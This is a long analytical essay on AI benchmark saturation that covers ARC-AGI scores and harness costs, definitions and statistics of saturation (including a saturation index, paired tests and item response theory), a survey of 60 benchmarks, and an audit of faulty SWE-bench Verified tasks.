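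Convention partly determines which of these harnesses gives a fair score. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, told The Decoder that companies may use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He conceded that companies would then use different settings, but considered this tolerable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. His rule suits a buyer, who wants to know what a model can do with the tools on sale. The Standard harness is better for measuring a trend, because a rise in the adapter scores may come from the model or from OpenAI's improvements to the software around it.

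Tufa Labs won the contest's ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, running offline within the contest's limits. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. These results show how far a suitable harness can make up for a much smaller model, but not that Tufa Labs's model is as capable as Astra, because the two results come from different sets of games and Tufa Labs built its system for this benchmark.

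### Puzzle skill and other skills

The ARC-AGI records avoid several problems of the price studies. One organisation ran the tests on tasks it had not published and recorded the cost, so the trend does not depend on developers' own scores or on guesses about token counts. The evidence for rapid gains at a fixed price is very strong for this one type of task.

The gains on ARC-AGI are probably larger than on tasks that receive less attention. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their models, which gave them a reason to work on the benchmark. According to The Decoder, laboratories tune their systems to the logic of the puzzles. A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn the puzzles' style from the many public examples.

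ARC Prize found signs of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents each grid as rows of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC's website uses for those digits. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes this helps models solve the first two versions of ARC, but cannot tell how much it helps or whether developers included the data on purpose.

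Systems that can only solve these puzzles make the low end of the frontier especially hard to interpret. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot's model, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which uses no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. That score is similar to the 12.64% that won third place on the private tasks in the 2025 contest, and AlexNot's cost was more than 5,000 times lower than that of NVARC's winning entry. A price series that includes such systems will show a huge fall in the cost of solving grid puzzles, even though customers looking for a cheaper chatbot have gained nothing.

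General models can also do well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. The October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a successor to the model that solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for two cents, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the best score by any model by then was 98.5%, and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best was 95.0%. But it scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

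## When a benchmark counts as saturated

Ten recent models are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it is saturated at the top by almost any definition. GPQA Diamond is nearly as clear a case. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists top scores of 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, a spread of about two questions on a 198-question test, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated.

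Most benchmarks are harder to classify because researchers use different criteria. Some count a benchmark as saturated when many models exceed a fixed score, and others when models match human experts. Two other criteria are that scores are close to the highest achievable, and that the best models no longer differ reliably. The same benchmark can be saturated by one criterion but not by another.

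### A fixed score

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, call a benchmark saturated when more than half of the tested models score above 80%. They gave 41 small open-weight models short user requests, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", and a list of intentions to choose from. On SNIPS, a dataset with only seven intentions, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged about 21% across the whole study.

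The rule works for SNIPS but fails for MASSIVE, a dataset with 60 intentions. No model passed 80% there, so the rule counts MASSIVE as unsaturated. Yet Ganesh and colleagues could not separate the top five models. In all ten pairwise comparisons the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.34, so differences of that size would be common between equally good models. (They used only 500 requests, and a larger sample might have separated some of the five.)

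The rule can also count a useful benchmark as saturated. If five models score 82%, 85%, 88%, 91% and 94% on 10,000 questions, all of them pass the threshold, but each score has a standard error below 0.4 points, so the ranking is reliable. Whether a benchmark counts as saturated also depends on which models are in the study. Adding 23 weak models would mean SNIPS no longer counts as saturated, even with every existing score unchanged.

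### Parity with people

Akhtar and colleagues reject human-level performance as a criterion for saturation. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and models that pass a human baseline may still differ from one another.

GPQA Diamond shows that a benchmark can remain unsaturated after models match experts. The usual expert baseline is 65%, and OpenAI's reasoning models had passed it by the spring of 2025. But Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. In the meantime, it still distinguished between models that scored well above the expert baseline.

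A benchmark can be saturated even if models still score below people. Suppose people score 99% on a test of 200 questions and the five best models score between 95% and 96%. The models' scores differ by at most two questions, which is too few to rank them, and the models have little left to gain.

The human baseline can be unclear. Artificial Analysis gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on the 198 Diamond questions, but an NYU post by one of GPQA's creators gives it as their accuracy on the full question set, before filtering. The Diamond set keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake, so those experts presumably scored higher on it than on the full set. Skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%, so "human level" on GPQA could mean very different scores.

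### The ceiling and wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys lower a benchmark's ceiling, the score a perfect solver would get. With 5% of the keys wrong, the ceiling is about 95%, or 96.25% if the faulty questions have no correct option and the solver guesses among four options.

The NYU post shows how a benchmark's makers can estimate the ceiling. Experts gave the question writer's answer 65% of the time on the complete set. The researchers read the experts' comments on the disagreements and found that in a quarter of them, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those questions as sound raises the ceiling by about 9 points, to 74%. For the Diamond set, the researchers put the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%, and guess that it is near the top of that range.

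Recent scores narrow the range. A model that scores 96.3% misses only about seven of the 198 questions, so at most about seven answer keys can be wrong, unless the model has learned to reproduce some of the errors. A strong model can predict, for example, when a question writer has relied on a common misconception. The post expects gains above the ceiling to come largely from this skill. If so, a rise from 95% to 96% is weak evidence of greater scientific knowledge.

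Errors in the answer key also make models look more alike well before they reach the ceiling. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, two models answer 99% and 96% of the other questions correctly, and neither model gives the key's wrong answers. Their measured scores are 94.1% and 91.2%. The weaker model makes four times as many mistakes on the correctly keyed questions, but it appears to make only about 1.5 times as many overall. In log-odds, the gap shrinks from 1.4 to 0.4. Error rates can be far higher than 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of that benchmark's problems.

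Some tasks may have a ceiling below 100% even without mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt resolves. The prompt for a formal proof resolves all of it. If a question depends on missing facts, the user can raise the ceiling by supplying them. Part of the uncertainty about a story comes from readers' tastes, and no extra information removes it.

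A benchmark can still separate models that score close to the ceiling. On a test of 10,000 questions, the difference between scores of 98% and 99% is about six times its standard error.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores both no longer distinguish the top models statistically and are approaching the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The cause may be a weakness that all current models share, noise in the scores, or a test that is insensitive to real differences.

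A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. In the spring of 2026, leading models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark was useless for choosing between them. By November, after one of the largest gains of the year, the top two models were 11 points apart in the same standard setup.

A benchmark can be saturated without being flawed. If it is a valid test of some skill, saturation may mean that models have mastered that skill. In the podcast, Burnham says that even a benchmark saturated on release is worth having, because it quantifies what had been a vague impression of progress.

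### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation uses the number of questions n and the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions:

effective size = √n

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / effective size )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between the two scores, and R is the observed difference divided by SE. The index is 1 when the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as R grows.

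If the first model scores 94% on a 198-question test and the fifth scores 92%, the two variance terms add up to 0.13. The square root of 198 is about 14.1, so the standard error is √(0.13/14.1), or 9.6 percentage points. R is the 2-point gap divided by the standard error, 2/9.6 = 0.21, which gives an index of about 0.96.

If the calculation uses all 198 questions instead of the square root of that number, the standard error is only 2.6 points, R rises to 0.78, and the index falls to about 0.54.

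The researchers divide the index into five bands. The last two columns of the table show how large the gap between the first and fifth models would have to be to fall in each band, on a 198-question test with a top score of 94%.

| Saturation band | Index | Gap, using √n | Gap, using full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 3.2 points | up to 0.8 points |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 3.2 to 6.5 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
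| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 6.5 to 13.5 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 13.5 to 31 | 2.9 to 6.2 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | over 31 | over 6.2 |

The two-point gap in the example counts as very high saturation with the default setting and as moderate saturation with the full n. With the default, saturation is "very low" only if the fifth model scores below about 63%.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Using the full n would give the largest benchmarks such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The square root is a practical adjustment, not an estimate of how much independent evidence the questions provide.

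Questions sometimes overlap, for example when several refer to the same passage. Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. Accounting for the overlap made the standard errors between 1.1 and about 3 times as large. The third column of the table shows the effective number of questions that corresponds to each increase.

| Benchmark | Questions | Effective number, allowing for overlap | Effective number in the index |
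|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | about 1,000 | 98 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | about 2,900 | 59 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | about 700 | 50 |

The index therefore assumes far more noise than overlap can explain. But using the full n also causes a problem, because the index compares the best and worst of five models, and chance would spread their scores even if all five were equally able. With independent errors, the expected gap between the first and fifth is about 1.6 times the standard error of a difference, which gives an index below 0.1. With the full n, five equally able models would therefore usually get a low saturation index. On a test of 198 questions, using the square root of n gives an index of about 0.8 for the same gap, which is more sensible but depends on overstating the noise.

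Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the results for their 60 benchmarks depend on these choices.

| Change to the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Full n instead of √n | 0.92 | 18.3% |
| Effective size of 1 for every benchmark | 0.88 | 23.3% |

With the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in their original band, although most of the others move to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, so the index is a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are. But any count of saturated benchmarks, including the survey's figure of nearly half, depends heavily on the formula for the effective size.

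The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. If the first and fifth models in the example scored 32% and 30% instead of 94% and 92%, the index would rise to 0.99, because chance errors are larger for scores nearer the middle of the scale. An analyst has to look at the scores themselves and estimate the ceiling separately.

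Majumdar applied the index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores near 100%. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one showed high saturation. Majumdar takes this as a sign that writing tasks have a lower ceiling. That may be right, but stagnation would produce the same pattern, and the index can't distinguish between the two explanations.

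### Comparing models in pairs

The standard error in the index treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones difficult. Miller recommends working with the difference between the models on each question. If r is the correlation between their scores across questions,

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)).

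When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the variances in it imply one half.)

As an invented example, suppose model A gets 940 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 920.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 910 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 50 |

An unpaired test of model A's 94% against model B's 92% has a standard error of 1.14 points, so the two-point gap is 1.75 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A paired test ignores the 960 questions on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, A should win about 20 of the other 40, with a standard error of about three. A won 30, which is more than three standard errors above 20, so the gap is significant under the paired test.

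Pairing helps less on a short test. In an exact paired test with one answer per question, a lead of five questions is never significant at the 5% level, even if the leading model is right on every question where only one of the two is (p = 0.0625). A lead of six questions can be significant (p = 0.031). On GPQA Diamond, six questions are worth 3 points. The top three scores on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page are 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a range equivalent to one and a half questions.

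Testers can also reduce noise by running each model several times and averaging the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model's answers to the same question vary between attempts, from data noise, which arises because another equally good set of questions would have favoured the models differently. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but Wang finds that this is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons.

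The programming test HumanEval has 164 questions. For a model that solves half of them, Wang calculates the difference from another model that would be significant:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

Many testers don't publish results for individual questions, so outsiders can't run the paired test. Wang's rule of thumb for this case is that, across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For scores of 94% and 92% on 198 questions, that is about 1.8 points. Using it in the saturation index would give about 0.3, on the border between low and moderate saturation. The two-point gap still wouldn't be significant, because significance would require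 a gap of about 3.5 points. Low saturation on the index therefore doesn't guarantee that the first and fifth models differ reliably.

How many models a tester can separate depends partly on the budget, because repeated runs make scores less noisy. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of a model's score by a third. Four answers cut it by half and six by five ninths, but repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. The cheapest benchmark in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* costs $13 per evaluation on average, so six runs cost $78. Six runs like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, which cost $26,000, would cost more than $150,000.

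Five models also form ten pairs, and each extra comparison adds a chance of a false result. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tests six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that a ranking needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

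### Why easy questions say little

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, explains why high scores make models hard to separate. In its simplest form, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use for language models, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

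p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its answer gives p(1 − p) units of information about its ability. This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. When p is 95%, it is 0.0475, or 19% of the maximum.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information relative to 50% | Questions needed to match 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 64% | 156 |
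| 90% | 36% | 278 |
| 95% | 19% | 526 |
| 99% | 4% | 2,525 |

If a model improves by 0.2 in log-odds, its chance of answering a question correctly rises from 50% to 55%, or from 95% to only 95.9%. The gain is smaller on the easier question by a factor of more than 5, but random variation is smaller by a factor of only about 2.3, so the improvement is harder to detect on the easier question.

A whole test with an average score of 95% usually provides even less information than the table implies. Suppose a model is certain to solve 178 of 198 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its expected score is still 95%, but only those 20 questions provide any information, and together they provide about half as much as 198 questions with a 95% chance each would.

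Similar patterns appear in real data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that many questions in a suite of 5,255 are passed by nearly every model or failed by nearly every model. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the share of questions that give almost no information about a model's ability was highest for the weakest and strongest models.

An average can therefore hide a real difference between models. If two models do equally well on the easiest 80% of questions but differ by 10 points on the rest, their overall scores differ by only 2 points. Sun and colleagues also show that if a model improves only at a difficulty level where the benchmark has no questions, its score may not change, however often the tester repeats the run. They found large gaps in the difficulty of the questions in many of the 25 benchmarks they studied.

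Researchers disagree about how well item response theory suits language models. Wang cites earlier studies in which it worked poorly, and notes that prediction noise makes it hard to judge individual questions. Sun and colleagues dealt with this noise by collecting up to 32 answers per question from each of 12 models on most of their benchmarks. The table's arithmetic only needs the chance of success, but a programme that picks the most informative questions depends on good estimates of their difficulty.

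### Saturation at a given price

Saturation is always relative to a group of models, because a question that the best models always solve may be one that a weaker model solves about half the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats a question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the group explicit by averaging a test's information over a band of ability, such as that of mid-tier or elite models.

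*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian developers' models have their strongest results. The paper attributes much of this to saturation among frontier models, but warns that developers may also omit scores for strategic reasons or to save money.

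A practical way to define the group is to cap the price, for example by calculating the index for only the five best models that cost no more than a tenth of a cent per question. *ActuBench* (2026) includes 100 multiple-choice questions on actuarial work, and the most accurate models all score near the maximum. Among the cheapest models, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters scored 97% for a fraction of a cent, while a Gemma 4 model running on consumer hardware scored 85%. That 12-point gap is about three standard errors even without pairing. The test can therefore still help a customer choose between the cheap models, though it is of very little help in choosing among the flagships.

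A harder benchmark can separate expensive models well but fail to separate cheap ones. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, while the best models scored between 50% and 63% in the standard setup. If other cheap models score about as low, the benchmark has stagnated at low prices.

Models with similar scores can still differ widely in cost. The total bill for ActuBench's multiple-choice questions ranged from almost nothing to a few dollars, a spread of six orders of magnitude. Paying for a flagship model added almost no accuracy on these questions. According to the paper, however, multiple-choice questions are not the hardest test for these models, so a cheap model that scores 97% may still be worse at open-ended work.

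Prices also change fast enough to measure easily. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the best scores on a saturated benchmark can rise by only a point or two. The main risk is choosing the wrong score to track. On 198 questions, a result of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a cheap model whose true level is 93% could reach 95% by luck and make the price of that score look too low. A threshold of 90% would be safer, because many models are clearly above it and an error of a point or two would seldom change which ones qualify.

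## What a survey of sixty benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their saturation index for 60 text benchmarks. For 29 of them the index was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and for 14 of those 29 it was at least 0.9. They also recorded each benchmark's design to find out whether some designs stay useful longer than others.

### Earlier plateaus

Researchers noticed benchmarks levelling off well before the current generation of models. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, the largest repository of such results. Only about half (1,935) had results from three or more dates, so many benchmarks are used too little to become saturated.

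The researchers sorted the curves of record scores for 654 of the better documented benchmarks by shape. Some benchmarks report several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then went flat, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, then, 39% had a late jump. The true share may be higher, since some of the others could have jumped after the data ended in 2022.

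Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a flat curve. The technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores may have reached the ceiling. The curve looks much the same in all three cases. Ott and colleagues did not try to work out which benchmark properties lead to a plateau, and Akhtar and colleagues set out to do so.

### Choosing and describing the sixty

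The survey drew mainly on 61 technical reports and model cards that large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. These mention 190 benchmarks, and a search of 186 highly cited papers added only two more. The researchers kept a benchmark from the developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. They also required public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a leaderboard with enough models, and they excluded tests with images or sound. They then added some multilingual, templated and open-ended benchmarks to have enough of each kind to compare.

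Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks on 14 properties, such as release date, number of questions, languages and who wrote the questions. A reviewer checked each entry. The scores of the top five models came from public leaderboards.

The paper contains some errors. Its example annotations list GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions instead of 198. With the listed scores, which range from 87.7% for the first model to 82.9% for the fifth, the index is 0.80 using the wrong question count and 0.88 using the right one, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated either way. The February 2026 preprint also has two lists of the 60 benchmarks that differ in two entries, and one list includes VizWiz, a test about photographs.

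The finding that nearly half are saturated applies to benchmarks that developers often quote. The share among benchmarks in general could be higher or lower. Older tests are more likely to be included because they have had more time to reach five mentions, but developers may stop quoting a test once every model does well on it.

### Six hypotheses

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
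| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No detectable difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | True in the raw data, but the English-only tests are 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic or hybrid ones | Expert-written, crowdsourced and synthetic tests | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic tests too recent to judge |
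| Closed formats, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No detectable difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | A slight rise with age; no significant link with use after allowing for age |
| Templated questions saturate faster than varied ones | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

The comparison of answer formats is the fairest of the six, because the two groups are similar in size and age. One would expect multiple-choice benchmarks to saturate sooner, since a model can guess or eliminate options. With only about 30 benchmarks in each group, the difference between the shares that are saturated would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a real difference of 20 points.

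The researchers attribute most of the multilingual tests' advantage to their being newer, at an average of 32.9 months old against 48.9 for the English-only tests. But the age trend in the survey is too weak to explain much. The share of benchmarks that are saturated is less than 12 percentage points higher among those over five years old than among those under two. If the rise is steady, a 16-month difference accounts for about 5 points at most. Either the raw gap was small or something besides age contributed to it. Models may be weaker in languages that are rare in their training data, as the hypothesis supposed.

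The results suggest that expert authorship helps a test resist saturation. Crowdsourced tests were saturated more often, but they were also older, and test age differed significantly by type of authorship (p = 0.0017). Expert-written tests were still less saturated at comparable ages. The paper gives ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples of tests that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. ARC-AGI is no longer a good example, because the best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in its first two versions.

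### Do private test sets help?

It is reasonable to expect private tests to last longer, because public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier work that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In another study, GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy.

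The survey found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and the researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone. But the survey included only four private benchmarks, so it was unlikely to find a difference. Even if all 29 highly saturated benchmarks had been public, the strongest possible result in favour of private tests, an exact test on the counts would have given a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant. Comparing the index values is more sensitive, but four values are still very few.

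The preprint counted eight private benchmarks and also found no difference. That is slightly better evidence, although the drop from eight to four suggests the category was hard to apply. The annotators had to record whether a benchmark and its answers were publicly accessible, and they could disagree about tests with public questions but withheld answers.

Florian Brand later extended the survey to 118 datasets with the help of AI. The larger survey revealed mislabelled data, but the result for private tests stayed the same.

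I find the ARC-AGI records more persuasive than the survey on this point. ARC Prize has never published the tasks it uses to test commercial models, yet scores on its third version rose from under 1% to 100% within eight months, in the more favourable harness. This shows that a private test can saturate fast. However, one family of benchmarks can't show whether ARC-AGI would have saturated even faster with public test tasks, and ARC Prize published many practice puzzles in the same style.

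Keeping a test private can make its scores more trustworthy, even if it does nothing to delay saturation. If five models all reach 95% on a public test, they may have memorised the answers rather than learned the skill, which is less likely on a private test. The survey doesn't capture this benefit because it measures only how close together the top scores are.

### What age stands for

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Neither trend is statistically significant. The 11.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 13 points even if each age group had contained 30 benchmarks, the most that a sample of 60 allows.

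The researchers also fitted a joint regression, which predicts the index from age, number of questions, measures of popularity, authorship and the other properties. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Public access, answer format and templating had no reliable effect. The regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, but a model with this many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks closely and still predict new ones poorly.

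Akhtar and colleagues interpret the effect of age as an effect of exposure. They think that as developers keep tuning their models against the same fixed test, the differences between the models shrink. They acknowledge in the paper that their analysis doesn't identify the cause. In slides from June 2026, they are less cautious and state that cumulative exposure drives convergence.

An alternative explanation is that old benchmarks are easier, because their makers wrote them to challenge the models of the time. A reading test from 2019 may be trivial for a model from 2025 even if the model's developer has never seen the test. If so, new questions in the same style would be saturated on the day of their release, even if they had been kept private until then. If exposure is the explanation, the top models should score lower on the new questions and differ more from one another.

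The survey's data on popularity fit the second explanation slightly better. If exposure were the main cause, heavily used benchmarks should be more saturated than neglected ones of the same age. After controlling for age, saturation had a correlation of only 0.22 with citations (p = 0.12) and 0.05 with the number of appearances in developers' reports (p = 0.73). This evidence is weak, because with a sample this small, the true correlation with citations could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.45. Nearly all the benchmarks were also popular enough to appear in several reports, so the survey provides little evidence about neglected ones.

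Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as leaked questions or wrong answers, and these were more often saturated than the other 20. They were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9. Models may have exploited the faults, but people may also have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

### Larger tests and the error term

Larger tests had lower saturation. Part of this result follows from the formula, because the index's estimated standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. The table shows this effect for three imaginary benchmarks on which the top-ranked model scores 90% and the fifth-ranked model scores 85%.

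| Questions | Saturation index | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.85 | High |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | Moderate |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | Low |

The scores are identical, so a regression on benchmarks like these would find a strong effect of test size even if test size had no influence on how far apart the models were. The effect is partly real, because a longer test measures each model more precisely, and a 5-point gap on 20,000 questions is much better evidence than the same gap on 200. But statistics alone can establish this, without a survey.

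It would be more informative to know whether large tests also have wider gaps between models. One could find out by repeating the regression with the gap itself in place of the index, or with the same effective size for every benchmark. The survey's data and code are public, so anyone can try this.

### Snapshots of leaderboards

The index is reliable only if the five scores used to compute it are. Many benchmarks have several leaderboards with different prompts or scoring rules, and some leaderboards stop adding new models. Akhtar and colleagues preferred leaderboards that were prominent, recent and verified, and recorded whether each one included leading models from 2025. They acknowledge that inconsistencies remain. If the top five models on an old benchmark are all old, its index reflects competition that ended years ago.

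A saturation rating can mislead even when it is based on current scores. When the researchers recorded GPQA Diamond's scores in late 2025, the best was 87.7%, and the index already put the benchmark in the "high" saturation band. Top scores have since risen by more than 8 points, passing 96%.

LiveBench is a more extreme case. Its makers update it regularly to keep leaked questions from inflating scores. The top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, which gives an index of 0.99, but they scored only around 79%. The paper calls this stagnation but still counts LiveBench among the 14 very highly saturated benchmarks, so the headline figures include tests on which models still had plenty of room to improve.

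At the other end, the index can make models look easier to separate than they are. The paper describes the 6.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as meaningful, although it is smaller than the estimated standard error of 8.6 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has "low" saturation, the gap was 11.4 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. By the paper's 95% criterion, the first and fifth models are indistinguishable on both tests.

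### Adding writing tests

In July 2026, Majumdar reused the survey's data on coding, mathematics and question answering and added seven writing benchmarks, including tests of stories and poems. Six of the seven were highly saturated. The study used the same formula and mostly the same data, so it extends the survey but is not an independent check of it.

The formula also suits writing tests poorly, because it estimates noise as if each answer were either right or wrong, and these tests usually award marks on a scale. Marks on a scale vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average, unless every mark is at one end of the scale or the other. The formula therefore tends to overstate the noise from sampling questions, which makes the benchmark look more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judges need their own error estimates. Without them, the high figure for writing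 is hard to interpret.

Among question-answering tests, Majumdar found that Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are relatively ambiguous, were highly saturated at scores well below perfect. SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, had higher scores and less saturation. Majumdar again attributes the difference to a lower ceiling on the ambiguous tests, but stale leaderboards could also produce it.

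### Designing and retiring benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to ensure that the differences they care about exceed the expected noise. That may require more questions, harder ones, or separate scores for different skills. The researchers also want leaderboards to show confidence intervals and the spread among the top models, so readers don't mistake a tiny lead for progress.

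The survey also recommends refreshing the questions, for example by rotating hidden subsets or collecting new questions that current models get wrong, but its results give this advice little support. LiveBench had one of the highest index values even though its questions are updated, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test that also adds new problems, had an index of 0.77. New questions of the same difficulty can prevent memorisation, but they won't separate models that have all become good at the task.

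The survey recommends that a benchmark's makers decide at the design stage whether to revise, expand or withdraw the test once it can no longer distinguish the leading models. The right choice depends on why the scores have converged. The test needs revision or expansion only if it is too noisy or too narrow to reveal the models' remaining weaknesses, not if the models have mastered the task.

Regulators can't easily make that distinction from a list of scores. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may go out of date faster than officials can replace them. They worry most about saturated tests with known faults, because high scores on these can lead people to think a question about AI's abilities is settled. They suggest an index that monitors saturation continuously, though it would depend on the same patchy leaderboards as the survey.

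## Audits and retirements of individual benchmarks

A leaderboard doesn't show why scores have stopped rising. To find out, evaluators have to read the questions that models keep failing and check whether a correct answer would have passed. They have done this for several well-known benchmarks, and have since dropped some and rebuilt others.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept the 500 that seemed fair. In each task, the model tries to fix a bug from one of 12 Python projects. It gets the bug report and the code from before the original fix, but not the tests used to check its own fix.

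The record then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

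| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails with an import error. In another task, the report describes one bug, but the tests cover three that the maintainers had fixed together.

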